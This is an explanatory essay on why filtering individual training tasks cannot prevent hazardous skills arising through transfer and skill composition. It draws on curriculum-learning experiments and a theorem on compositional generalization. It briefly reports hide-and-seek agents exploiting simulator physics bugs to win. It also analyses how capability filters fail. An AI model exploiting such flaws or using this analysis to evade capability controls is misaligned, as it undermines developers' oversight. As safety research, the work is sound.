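# Why filtering individual training tasks cannot rule out hazardous skills acquired through transfer

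## Task filters, transfer and the argument against relying on filters alone

Some AI systems learn from tasks that another program writes for them. A generator proposes a task ("pick up the red box", "find the bug in this function"), the learner attempts it, a scoring program grades the attempt, and training makes the learner more likely to produce attempts that score well. A long training run can include far more tasks than any person could read, so a developer who worries about what the system might learn will probably automate the checking too. A task filter is a rule or classifier, placed between the generator and the learner, that inspects training tasks one at a time and blocks those it classes as hazardous. It would stop a task that asks for a program to break into a hospital's server, for example, but allow one that asks for a program to sort a list of names.

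Even a task filter that never makes a mistake cannot guarantee that the learner ends up without dangerous abilities. The filter checks only the skills that tasks require, and learners routinely acquire others. This argument is simple, but it is easy to overstate.

### Curricula, transfer and skills

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, described a working system of this kind for video games, though without a filter for danger. SIMA 2 is an agent that takes the game's screen as input and operates a keyboard and mouse. Gemini, a general-purpose Google model, sets it tasks that look achievable from the current state of the game. Gemini also scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success, and the agent trains on these scored attempts. The team could shift the whole distribution of tasks by rewording the task setter's prompt. In *Absolute Zero* (2025),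 a single language model both writes coding tasks at the limit of its own reasoning and learns by solving them.

An automatic curriculum is a process that generates or selects a learner's next tasks according to what the learner can already do. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (2020), a survey of methods for agents that learn by trial and error, also defines the field by this adjustment to the learner's abilities. An open-ended learner is a system that keeps acquiring new skills from a stream of new tasks, with no fixed end point.

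Automatic curricula already filter tasks by difficulty. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes DeepMind's agent AdA, reports that most randomly drawn tasks were too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. One remedy admits a task only if two policies' scores on it meet set conditions. Another keeps an archive of the tasks expected to teach the agent the most and draws on it repeatedly. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that traces the research behind AdA, both remedies beat uniform sampling and improved the agent's generalization as well as its learning speed. A safety filter would therefore be part of a training process that engineers have tuned to make the learner good at tasks it was not trained on.

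That effect is called transfer, which means improvement on a task that the learner did not train on, caused by training on other tasks. Curriculum designers depend on it when they include easy tasks to help the learner with harder ones later. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) treats transferring knowledge between tasks as part of the method. To measure transfer, researchers use held-out tasks, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. The SIMA Team held out all of Minecraft from SIMA 2's gameplay training, yet the agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for its predecessor. Some of the gain surely comes from what Gemini had already learned about Minecraft from text and images, and the comparison cannot separate that from skill carried over from other games.

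Transfer often works by composition, which means solving a new task by combining simpler skills learned separately, called the task's component skills. A hazardous skill is one that would allow serious harm if someone used it, but most of its component skills are not hazardous. Many are dual-use skills, which serve both harmless and harmful ends. For example, an engineer repairing a flaw in a program and a thief exploiting it both have to find it first. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, make this point about attempts to delete knowledge from a trained model. Knowledge can be fairly local, such as a fact or a pattern, but a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge at once, so a harmful capability can arise from pieces that are each harmless. Their example is a model that reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts.

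A skill also differs from a disposition, which is what a learner tends to do. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, because training a model to refuse changes its disposition and can leave the ability intact. Barez and colleagues observe that removal methods based on light retraining usually mask capabilities, which then resurface under attack or after further changes to the model. Task filters are attractive because they target the ability itself. Nobody can elicit a skill that the learner never acquired, although someone with access to the model's parameters may still be able to train it in. For models whose parameters anyone can download, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think developers can at best hope to make such retraining sufficiently laborious.

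### The argument in three sets

Call the set of training tasks S and the set of hazardous tasks H, where a task is hazardous if success at it would demonstrate a hazardous skill. After training, give the learner every task one might care about, and let C be the set on which its success rate reaches some chosen threshold. A perfect task filter ensures that

S ∩ H = ∅,

which means that no training task is hazardous. Safety, in the sense that concerns skills, requires that

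C ∩ H = ∅,

which means that the learner succeeds at no hazardous task. To see what lies between the two statements, split C into the tasks the learner trained on and the tasks it did not:

C ∩ H = (C ∩ S ∩ H) ∪ ((C \ S) ∩ H).

The filter empties the first part, since no task is in both S and H. The remaining part, (C \ S) ∩ H, contains the hazardous tasks that the learner can do without having trained on them. The filter has checked none of these, because it is applied only to candidates for S.

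If C \ S were empty, the guarantee would hold. A lookup table that stores only the answers to the training tasks has this property, but it isn't worth training. People build learners because C is larger than S. A coding model, for example, is useful if it can fix programs that did not exist when it was trained. The developer therefore needs C to extend well beyond S without overlapping H, and a filter that checks tasks one at a time cannot control where C extends. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) proposed almost this problem as a benchmark, in which a search process must do well on a list of wanted niches without ever finding good solutions for a list of unwanted ones.

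The closest published argument to this one is about deleting data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) consider the most thorough form of deletion, which is to remove the offending items from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Even this does not guarantee what the new model will or will not produce. A model trained without any record of a particular telephone number still learns from other numbers what telephone numbers look like, and may generate the missing one. Bogen and colleagues attribute this to the same ability to generalize that makes the models useful.

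In the definition of C, a sensible threshold for hazardous tasks may be far lower than the one a customer would apply to useful tasks, and a lower threshold makes C larger. If a learner carries out an attack successfully once in a hundred attempts, a threshold of 50% would leave the attack out of C. But someone who can run a hundred independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

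### A robot in a pen

In a hypothetical example, a simulated robot is in a pen with smooth walls three metres high and a gate whose latch is two metres above the floor. The robot can reach 1.2 metres above whatever it is standing on. The pen also contains a few boxes, each half a metre tall. The robot trains elsewhere on three kinds of task: stacking one box on another, climbing onto platforms up to a metre high, and opening latches within easy reach. The developer does not want the robot to leave the pen, so H contains the single task "get out", and the filter blocks every task that involves the pen, its gate or an escape of any kind.

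The robot is 80 centimetres short of the latch from the floor and 30 centimetres short from the top of one box. From the top of two stacked boxes it can reach 2.2 metres, and it opens the gate. All three skills are necessary, because without stacking the robot stays 30 centimetres too low, without climbing it never leaves the floor, and without practice on latches it can touch this one but not work it. No task required the robot to leave, and the filter made no error on any task it let through.

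Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formalizes this pattern for systems assembled from several agents or tools. The model has a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each stating that a certain group of capabilities together yields another. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the rules eventually produce from it, and a set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule requires both capabilities, but the closure of their union contains f. A companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), restates the proof in a logic programming language with the single rule p₁ ∧ p₂ ⇒ q, and finds the same failure in any system whose rules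 include this "and". In the robot example, stacking and climbing form one safe set and operating latches forms another, but together these skills let the robot open the gate.

As Spera acknowledges, the mathematics is old; computer security has dealt for decades with harmless permissions that add up to a dangerous one. It also has limited bearing on learners, because a rule in the formal model fires whenever its ingredients are present. A trained robot may have all three skills and still only push boxes around the pen, because chaining skills in a new setting is a separate ability. The theorem shows that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, but experiments are needed to find out how often real learners combine their skills.

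Given a complete list of the rules, a filter could always block the hazardous skill by finding each minimal unsafe combination and withholding one member of it. Withholding the latch lessons, for example, would keep the robot where it is. But a neural network does not come with a list of rules, and there may be other routes to the same end. A robot that never learned to stack might drag a table to the gate. Withholding components also removes useful abilities, because most components are dual-use. A robot that cannot open latches cannot open cupboards. Bogen and colleagues give the example of school chemistry, from which a capable reader can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A model without any school chemistry would be safer in that respect but much less useful. They warn policymakers against hoping for a model that can do "everything but X".

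The sets also keep changing in an open-ended learner. Suppose the robot learned to stack and climb in March and meets its first latch in June. A filter that examines one task at a time will give the same result for the latch lesson whatever came before it, even though the lesson completes the set only because of the earlier ones. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore treat the safety of such systems as varying over time and needing repeated checks.

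### No guarantee, and still some help

A guarantee covers every hazardous task, so a single exception breaks it, even if the filter keeps out nearly everything else. The argument does not predict that an exception will occur. C can extend far beyond S without reaching H, and probably does for some learners and some skills.

The SIMA 2 research includes a case where a skill did not transfer well. The SIMA Team tested ordinary Gemini models, which had no gameplay training, on the games and research environments in which SIMA 2 had trained. After considerable work on the prompts, the smaller model succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger at 7.0%. Training on an enormous amount of text and images had given these models very little ability to play. If playing video games had been the hazardous skill, leaving gameplay out of training would have been a fairly good safeguard for these models,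 at least against anyone who needed a reliable player.

The argument against relying on task filters also applies to data filtering, which removes documents, sequences or words on a hazardous subject before a model trains. Data filtering has a mixed record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more so when developers exclude a broad domain of knowledge than when they target a narrow behaviour. Casper and colleagues report that it clearly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but they also cite one implementation that another team found ineffective. They leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. Bogen and colleagues are sceptical about guarantees but accept that removing data may make the unwanted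 output less likely.

"Do filters work?" is therefore too coarse a question, and it helps to split it into three. Let a be the success rate on a hazardous task h for a learner trained without any filter, b the rate for an otherwise identical learner trained with the filter, and c a floor, such as the score from blind guessing.

The difference a − b, the score without the filter minus the score with it, measures how much exclusion lowers the skill. If a model scored 70% on a four-option multiple-choice test without the filter and 40% with it, exclusion would have removed 30 points. Obtaining a is expensive because someone has to train an otherwise identical model without the filter and then keep it from people who might misuse it.

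We can use b − c to estimate how much of the skill returns through transfer. Guessing earns 25% on such a test, so b − c is 15 points in the same invented example. Some of those points may not come from transfer, because real filters leak, letting through some of what they are meant to remove. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, that still draws a recognizable Mickey. Its training data included people's own photographs of the character, perhaps from visits to Disney World. A better filter could in principle stop this kind of leak. Transfer is what would remain even with a perfect filter, so researchers have to rule out leaks before they can attribute the remaining points to transfer.

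In Spera's model, someone who knows the rules could predict b before training from the list of permitted tasks. The time needed to compute everything that a set of capabilities yields grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. Nobody has such rules for neural networks. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge, in practical settings, from harmless data that a filter has approved, and they add that a usable theory for predicting what capabilities emerge in current models remains out of reach. With such a theory, a developer could screen whole sets of tasks for what they would jointly produce, and the argument against filters would be much weaker. Without one, the developer finds out what is in C by running a capability evaluation, which tests the trained learner.

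## Skills that no task asked for in open-ended learners

The robot that left its pen was hypothetical, but researchers have seen real learners do comparable things. In the experiments below, agents and language models became good at things that their training tasks did not describe, or described only in part. All of these skills were harmless, such as building forts or solving maths problems, so the experiments can show how an unrequested skill arises but not how often a dangerous one would.

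### How a curriculum picks the next task

An automatic curriculum repeats a loop in which a generator produces a task, the system estimates whether it is too easy or too hard for the current learner, and the learner trains on it if it is neither. As the learner improves, some of the old tasks become too easy, and some that were rejected as too hard come within reach.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives exact rules for the second step. Its agents played games in XLand, a simulated 3D world built at DeepMind, where scores range from 0 to 900 points. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each try every proposed task ten times. Under the paper's illustrative thresholds, a task enters training only if the agent never scores above 450 (otherwise it is too easy) and beats the random policy by at least 2 points every time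 (otherwise it is too hard). The random policy must also average less than 5 points, because an agent learns little from a task that rewards random actions.

Other systems, such as the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), rank tasks by a single number called learnability. If the learner succeeds at a task with probability p, the task's learnability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always or never succeeds.

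Both methods use only scores, so they treat two tasks with the same success rate the same way, even if one is stacking boxes and the other is picking a lock.

### Hide-and-seek

A curriculum can also arise without a program that writes tasks. In a competitive game, each side makes the other side's task harder as it improves. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used this to train two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stand still at the start while the hiders prepared. After that, the hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents were also penalized for straying too far from the play area. OpenAI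 noted in its summary of the study that nothing directly rewarded the agents for using objects.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were barricading themselves in with boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to bring a ramp to the barricade and climb over, and the hiders needed only 10 million more to start locking the ramps out of the way beforehand. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there, but by 380 million episodes the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the hiders' shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents holding a box could move with it even when they were off the ground. The hiders eventually learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

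The agents exploited other flaws in the simulator. Some hiders learned to use errors in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena, and some seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

The task descriptions would have given a filter almost no information about the skills the agents learned. The description amounts to "stay out of sight" for one team and "keep the others in sight" for the other, without saying how to do either, and it would have been the same in the first episode as in the four hundred millionth. A thoughtful reviewer who noticed the boxes might have predicted forts, but OpenAI says that its own researchers did not know the environment supported some of the strategies that emerged. The amount of training also mattered. Agents trained on smaller batches of experience in the same game never learned to defend against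 ramps in the episodes allotted to them.

Strictly speaking, none of this is transfer, because the agents used their tools in the task they had trained on. A filter that passed hide-and-seek would have been wrong about what the task itself teaches, which is a different failure from missing what the agents can do elsewhere. When Baker and colleagues tested for transfer, the agents trained on hide-and-seek outperformed the comparison agents on three of five new tasks, and only by small margins. According to OpenAI, the agents could move objects precisely enough to build a shelter during the game but could not readily use that skill in other settings. Hide-and-seek is therefore good evidence that training on a harmless goal can teach skills the task didn't ask for, but rather weak evidence that those skills carry over to new tasks.

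### Games kept out of training

XLand provides better evidence of transfer. Stooke and colleagues built its games from simple conditions, such as a player holding a sphere, a cube being near a pyramid, or a player seeing an opponent, and their negations. A goal could offer several alternatives, each combining several conditions. About 200 conditions, combined in three alternatives of three conditions each, give more than 10¹⁸ different goals. The agent earned a point for every time step in which its goal was satisfied.

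For testing, the team set aside 1,678 combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The generator rejected any training task that overlapped with this set. The team also designed 42 games by hand and kept them out of training. This works like an error-free task filter, except that it removes test games instead of hazardous tasks.

In 95% of the test tasks, the final agent earned a reward on at least one of the 900 time steps, and the team found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for a human. The agent's scores on the hand-made games are a better measure of its competence. It averaged 585 points on them, at least 65% of what a perfect player could have earned.

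Hide-and-seek was one of the games held out of training. The agent did train on games in which its goal was to see the other player, but the other player always had a goal other than hiding. The team took 13 successive snapshots of the agent from its final stage of training and had every snapshot play every other in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots were better at both hiding and seeking, although none had trained against another. Stooke and colleagues think the agent must have picked up the relevant behaviour in other games. A filter set to block hide-and-seek would have correctly allowed the training games with the goal "see the other player", because the other player was not trying to hide in them.

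In another test, which resembles the robot in the pen, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor in a world with no ramp, a situation that the training generator could not produce. It searched for a way up and began throwing objects. A slab landed with one end on the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place with a gadget it had used in training and walked up. Stooke and colleagues present this as a case study of one episode, and they acknowledge that the agent may simply throw objects when it has found no better option. One lucky throw is little evidence of how reliably the agent could do this again.

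XLand makes filters look somewhat worse than they might be in practice, because a developer worried about hide-and-seek would be unlikely to block only that exact game. Banning every goal that includes seeing an opponent would probably have made the agent worse at seeking, but also worse at capture the flag.

### Language models as task writers

The training tasks in these two experiments, from 2019 and 2021, were fixed rules or logical formulas. Language models now write tasks as text and program code, which gives a filter much more information to examine.

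Mitsides and colleagues used an open-weight language model to write levels for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools, and descend through dungeon floors with increasingly dangerous monsters. Their system, Dreaming in Code, picks an earlier level that the agent completes at least half the time, but whose existing variants have all proved too hard. The language model receives a description of that level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level, and writes code for it. The code can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and some of the rules. If it runs, the system adds the level to the training set. One early level had the agent make iron armour with the workstations already built and materials nearby. A later variant removed this help, and others added monsters or sent the agent down to the second dungeon floor.

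The agents' mean score on 1,024 unseen worlds was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative method. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, against 15%. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, compared with 0% for every other method.

A filter could easily have read these levels. The hand-written levels that start the process have objectives written in plain words, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie, and the code lists the achievements that count as success. A rule against fighting gnomes would presumably have caught the levels where agents practised such fights, which Mitsides and colleagues credit for the agents' success. It would have missed the armour levels, although the agents relied on better equipment to survive long enough to meet a gnome.

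Dreaming in Code does not test held-out skills, because the full game, including the gnomes, always made up 20% of training. Agents trained with the other methods also practised on the full game but never learned to beat the gnomes, apparently because they lacked the intermediate steps. This favours filters in one respect, since it shows that withholding the right steps can keep a skill out of reach even when the learner can practise it directly. But the developer would have to know which steps to withhold, and "make iron armour" does not look like a step towards beating gnomes.

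*Absolute Zero* is a clearer example of a skill transferring from one domain to another. In it, a language model writes coding puzzles and learns by solving them. The model had to predict the output of a short Python program, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program to fit some examples. After this training, two models with seven billion parameters each improved on mathematics tests by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. The system had a safety filter that rejected programs using certain software packages, to protect the computer running them. If mathematics had been the forbidden subject, filtering the puzzles for mathematical content would have blocked few of them.

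The models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before they wrote their first puzzle, so the puzzle training may only have taught them to use what they knew. Practice with code also does not always help this much. The same paper reports that specialist coding models, trained by similar methods on other coding tasks, gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

### Control and creativity

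Researchers who study open-ended systems have long worried about this kind of surprise, and they disagree about what follows from it. Ecoffet and colleagues trace the difficulty to indirect incentives. A developer can reward a classifier directly for accuracy, but can only set up conditions that might lead an open-ended process to invent things. Their example is biological evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction and eventually produced human intelligence. They also compare two imaginary societies pursuing the same technology. One lets its scientists study and publish freely, and may come up with new weapons along the way. The other tells its scientists what to work on and restricts what they share, and probably makes much less progress. They do not claim to know the best arrangement, and they think open-ended processes may have large-scale regularities that people could learn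 to predict.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) are more enthusiastic. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, they argue that a system cannot surpass people across a wide range of tasks by training on a fixed stock of human data, however large, and must keep making its own discoveries. They want people to guide those discoveries towards knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from, and they consider research on open-ended systems essential to using increasingly general AI safely.

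Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always meet later ones that are harder to predict than earlier ones, and learnable if an observer who keeps studying them gets better at predicting them. This is a problem for filters because a filter whose rules never change is much like the observer who has stopped learning. They apply the definition to AdA, DeepMind's successor to the XLand agent. A person trying to predict what AdA could do would have kept encountering new abilities for about a month of training, after which the novelty levelled off.

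Sheth and colleagues build on this definition to argue that an adequate rule may stop working as the learner gains skills and its environment changes with it, so people have to keep revising their guidance. In their formal version, an observer at time t judges one future product acceptably safe, but a still later product exceeds the same risk threshold.

That formula describes how a safety judgment can fail but does not show that it will, because new skills need not be dangerous. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned Go largely by playing against itself, meets Hughes and colleagues' definition because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, but all of its discoveries were about Go. The game's rules limited what it could learn far more securely than a filter on individual games could have. Dreaming in Code has a similar limit, since its language model can rearrange Craftax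 but cannot add new physics to it. Staleness is a much bigger concern for learners whose tasks can be any computer program, because no such boundary limits the skills they could learn.

### Steering the generator

A developer could also steer the generator to propose tasks that lead towards wanted skills and away from hazardous ones. Steering could shape the whole curriculum, including the order and combinations of tasks, whereas a filter can only reject tasks the generator proposes. The idea is plausible, since SIMA 2's developers could shift its tasks by rewording a prompt. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Mitsides and colleagues, who removed parts of their generator one at a time and measured the agents' mean score on unseen worlds.

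| Version of the generator | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 48.55 |
| Earlier level chosen at random as the starting point | 46.44 |
| Language model sets goals but cannot change the world or rules | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no earlier level and no information about the agent | 41.12 |
| No generator, training on the ordinary game | 41.59 |

A language model that writes levels without knowing how the agent is doing is thus no better than having no generator. Choosing the starting level at random is the most interesting change for safety. It reduced the mean score by only about 4%, but cut success against gnome warriors from 14.7% to 0.6% and against archers from 11.2% to 0.1%. This small adjustment to the generator nearly eliminated two skills and left most others in place, which is what a developer would want from steering.

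The researchers discovered that this adjustment suppressed those skills only when they later tested the agents on each achievement; they had not chosen it for that purpose. Deliberate attempts to steer towards a particular result have been less predictable. Baker and colleagues found that agents playing hide-and-seek in less varied worlds developed fewer skills, so crude steering worked. But when they changed the rules of one variant to encourage large forts, the agents developed an unexpected strategy instead. In XLand, an outer process kept adjusting the thresholds for accepting tasks to improve the agents' overall performance. The training games became more competitive and the opponents stronger, although nobody had asked for either.

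An agent can also fail to learn the skill a task was designed to teach. Mitsides and colleagues report that without a bonus for completing a level's stated goal, agents collected easy rewards elsewhere in the level and never practised the intended skill. They solved this by making the bonus at least twice the agent's recent average score on the full game. The level's description was accurate with or without the bonus, but what the agent learned depended on the rewards.

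All of these attempts steered towards a goal. To steer away from a hazardous skill, the generator would need a measure of how close the learner is to acquiring it, just as the generator in Dreaming in Code receives the agent's success rate on each achievement. Someone would have to test the learner for the hazardous skill during training and change the curriculum when the score began to rise. The benchmark that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, which lists wanted and unwanted niches, would be a reasonable place to try this.

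## A theorem on learning a few tasks and mastering exponentially many

The agents in XLand and Craftax learned skills that their tasks did not require, but nobody could have calculated in advance how many training tasks that would take. The calculation is possible for one idealized kind of task. In *Task Generalization with Autoregressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner can master an enormous family of tasks after training on a small random sample of them, as long as the tasks are built from a shared set of steps. The sample is so small that any particular forbidden task will almost certainly be missing from it, even without a filter.

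### The family of tasks

Each task is a chain of T steps. Each step applies one of D possible operations, which can use the original input and the results of all earlier steps. The choice of operation at each step determines the task, so the family contains D^T tasks. For example, ten possible operations at each of five steps give 100,000 tasks.

Nobody tells the learner which operations a task uses. It gets many examples of each training task, and every example shows an input and the result of each step. Later, it gets a few examples of a new task, called demonstrations, and has to identify the operation at each step. It can then carry out the task on other inputs.

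Training on D ln(100DT) randomly drawn tasks is enough for this to work with a probability of about 98%. In the example, 10 × ln(5,000) is about 85.2, so 86 training tasks suffice for a family of 100,000. The number of training tasks needed grows very slowly with the length of the chain. With ten steps instead of five, the family would contain ten billion tasks, but the learner would need to train on only 93.

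The theorem has three main assumptions. First, any two options for the same step must produce results that an observer can tell apart. Second, the training tasks must be independent random draws, with every task in the family equally likely. Third, each training task must have ample data; strictly speaking, the result holds in the limit of unlimited data.

### Why so few tasks are enough

The learner must have seen every option at every step, but these can be spread across different tasks. The example has 50 step-option pairs, and each training task covers five of them. Ten well-chosen tasks could therefore cover all 50, but randomly drawn tasks repeat some pairs, so more are needed. The probability that a given pair is missing is 0.9 for one random task and 0.9⁸⁶, or about 0.012%, for all 86. Summing over the 50 pairs gives at most a 0.6% chance that the learner has missed any of them. The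 theorem's formula comes from setting a slightly looser version of this sum equal to 1%.

The learner can then identify a new task one step at a time. It compares the first results in the demonstrations with what the first step did in each training task, keeps the best match, and moves on to the second step. With 86 training tasks and five steps, it makes 430 comparisons.

How many demonstrations this takes depends on how different the options are. Let δ be the separation constant, defined so that for any two options at a step, some observable outcome is more likely under one than under the other by at least δ. With ℓ demonstrations, a standard bound puts the chance that one comparison goes wrong at no more than e^(−δ²ℓ/2). Setting 430 times this bound equal to 1% gives

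ℓ = 2 ln(43,000) / δ².

If δ is 0.5, the result is about 85.4, so the learner can identify the unseen task from 86 demonstrations. The number of training tasks is also 86, but this is a coincidence. If δ is 0.1, the learner needs more than 2,100 demonstrations.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an everyday example of poor separation. The pairs "Japan, Tokyo" and "France, Paris" fit both the rule "name the capital" and the rule "name the largest city", so they don't determine the answer for the United States. Adding "Australia, Sydney" would rule out the first. In one of the paper's tests, a large language model had to infer from eight demonstrations which sport to name for a country. It was right about 60% of the time when the demonstrations fitted only one rule and 20% when they fitted several.

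### Blocking a task or blocking a step

Suppose that one of the 100,000 tasks is hazardous and that an error-free task filter removes it whenever it is drawn. The chance that it appears among 86 random draws is about 0.09%, so in more than 99.9% of training runs the filter removes nothing and the learner is identical to one trained without the filter. In the remaining runs, the filter replaces one task, and the other 85 very probably cover the same steps.

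For the filter to make a difference, a developer has to block more than the hazardous task itself. The developer could remove every task that shares two particular steps with it, so that the learner never sees that combination, or remove every task that uses one of its required options at the same step.

| What the filter removes | Tasks lost out of 100,000 | Does any option disappear from a step? |
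|---|---|---|
| The hazardous task | 1 | No |
| Every task with the same options at two chosen steps | 1,000 | No |
| Every task with the same option at one chosen step | 10,000 | Yes |

Only the last of these undermines the proof, because it withholds something the learner needs. It also excludes a tenth of the family, or 10,000 tasks, most of which are presumably harmless.

The share of tasks lost depends on how specialized the blocked step is. If each step had 100 options instead of ten, blocking one option would remove only 1% of the family. Several hazardous tasks may also share a step, so that a single block prevents all of them. But if five hazardous tasks had nothing in common and the filter blocked one of ten options at a different step for each, the developer would lose 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of all tasks.

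Blocking a step also requires a very accurate filter. If the filter removes 99% of the 10,000 tasks that use the blocked option, 100 remain. A sample of 86 tasks then has about a 9% chance of including at least one of them, and a training run of 5,000 tasks has over a 99% chance. Under the theorem's assumption of ample data, one such task is enough for the model to learn the missing step.

Real networks seem to need more than one exposure. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained networks on tasks that combined several modules from a fixed set. The networks generally failed on tasks that needed a module absent from training, and they did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) found that one piece of evidence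 linking two interchangeable inputs was in principle enough to solve their test problems, but that networks learned much faster with several. A filter that misses some examples of a component may therefore be more useful than the theorem suggests, at least in short training runs.

### Parity, arithmetic and translation

Abedsoltan and colleagues used small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to test their theory on parity functions. The input is a row of zeros and ones, and each task has a hidden set of positions in the row. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 5, for example, the row 101101 has 0, 1 and 0 in them, so the answer is 1.

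Parity fits the theorem if the solver takes one position at a time and keeps a running answer, which in this case is 0, then 1, then 1. The solver chooses one position at each step, so D is the length of the row and T is the number of hidden positions. The separation constant is 0.5, because two different choices lead to different answers on exactly half of all rows.

When the examples included the running answers, a model trained on 122 tasks generalized to about 6,400. When the examples gave only the final answer, the models did not generalize in this way. The theorem helps explain the difference. Without the running answers, each set of hidden positions is a single indivisible option, so T is 1 and D is the number of tasks in the family. The number of random draws given by the formula, D ln(100D), is then larger than the number of tasks, and learning some tasks does not remove the need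 to train on the others.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also found that models generalized to unseen chains in arithmetic and translation. The hidden choice at each step was whether to add or multiply in the arithmetic tasks, and which language to translate a word into next in the translation tasks.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found an even sharper effect of written-out reasoning. Their models applied chains of letter-substitution tables, named in the prompt, to short strings. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the possible chains and tested them on the rest. Models that wrote out the string after each substitution were almost perfect on unseen chains, while models that gave only the final string scored 0% at every chain length from two to six. This is a problem for filtering because modern language models routinely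 write out their reasoning.

Models that answer directly can still appear to generalize when different chains produce the same result. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then moving each one forward in the alphabet usually gives the same result as doing these steps in the opposite order. In experiments with string operations like these, Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test chains that had an equivalent in training. The accuracy of direct models rose from about 0% when no test chains had an equivalent to roughly 80% when all of them did. A filter that blocks one description of a hazardous task but lets through another way to get the same result therefore does very little to stop a model from learning the task, even if the model cannot combine skills at all.

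### Training on nearly everything except one step

The theorem's second assumption, random sampling, also matters in practice. In a further parity experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues trained on nearly all the tasks but deliberately chose which ones to leave out. The model still reached 96.2% accuracy on unseen tasks when two positions never appeared together in a training task, but accuracy fell to 45.6%, no better than chance, when one position never appeared at one of the steps.

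The last two rows of the table show these two versions. Withholding a combination made little difference, since the model had practised both halves separately. The model failed when a component was withheld at one step, although it had trained on far more tasks than the theorem requires. Pruthi and colleagues found a more gradual version of this effect. Accuracy declined steadily as the positions of operations in training and testing diverged, even for models that wrote out their steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports only modest gains on tasks that need a skill the model never practised.

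This is the best evidence so far that a filter can prevent a skill, but it may not hold when components resemble one another. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) studied models that translate English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as the object of a sentence, and the models scored 0% when tested on sentences with such phrases as subjects. When a different kind of phrase, such as "a man painting the spaceship", was added to the training sentences as both subject and object, the average score on the original test rose to 32%, though with large differences between runs. When the new phrases appeared only as subjects, the score stayed near zero.

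Apparently the models could infer that the two kinds of phrase were interchangeable only after seeing both in the same role. In parity, by contrast, practice with position 4 teaches a model nothing about what position 5 contains. A developer who withholds a component would also need to consider its close relatives, and withholding those too would have further drawbacks.

### What carries over to hazardous skills

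The learner in the theorem needs demonstrations at the time of use. Someone who can supply 86 correct examples of a hazardous task, including the result of every step, probably already knows how to do it. The learner would mostly add speed and scale, for example by repeating a known kind of break-in against new targets. That could still be serious, but it is different from giving a novice an ability they could not otherwise obtain.

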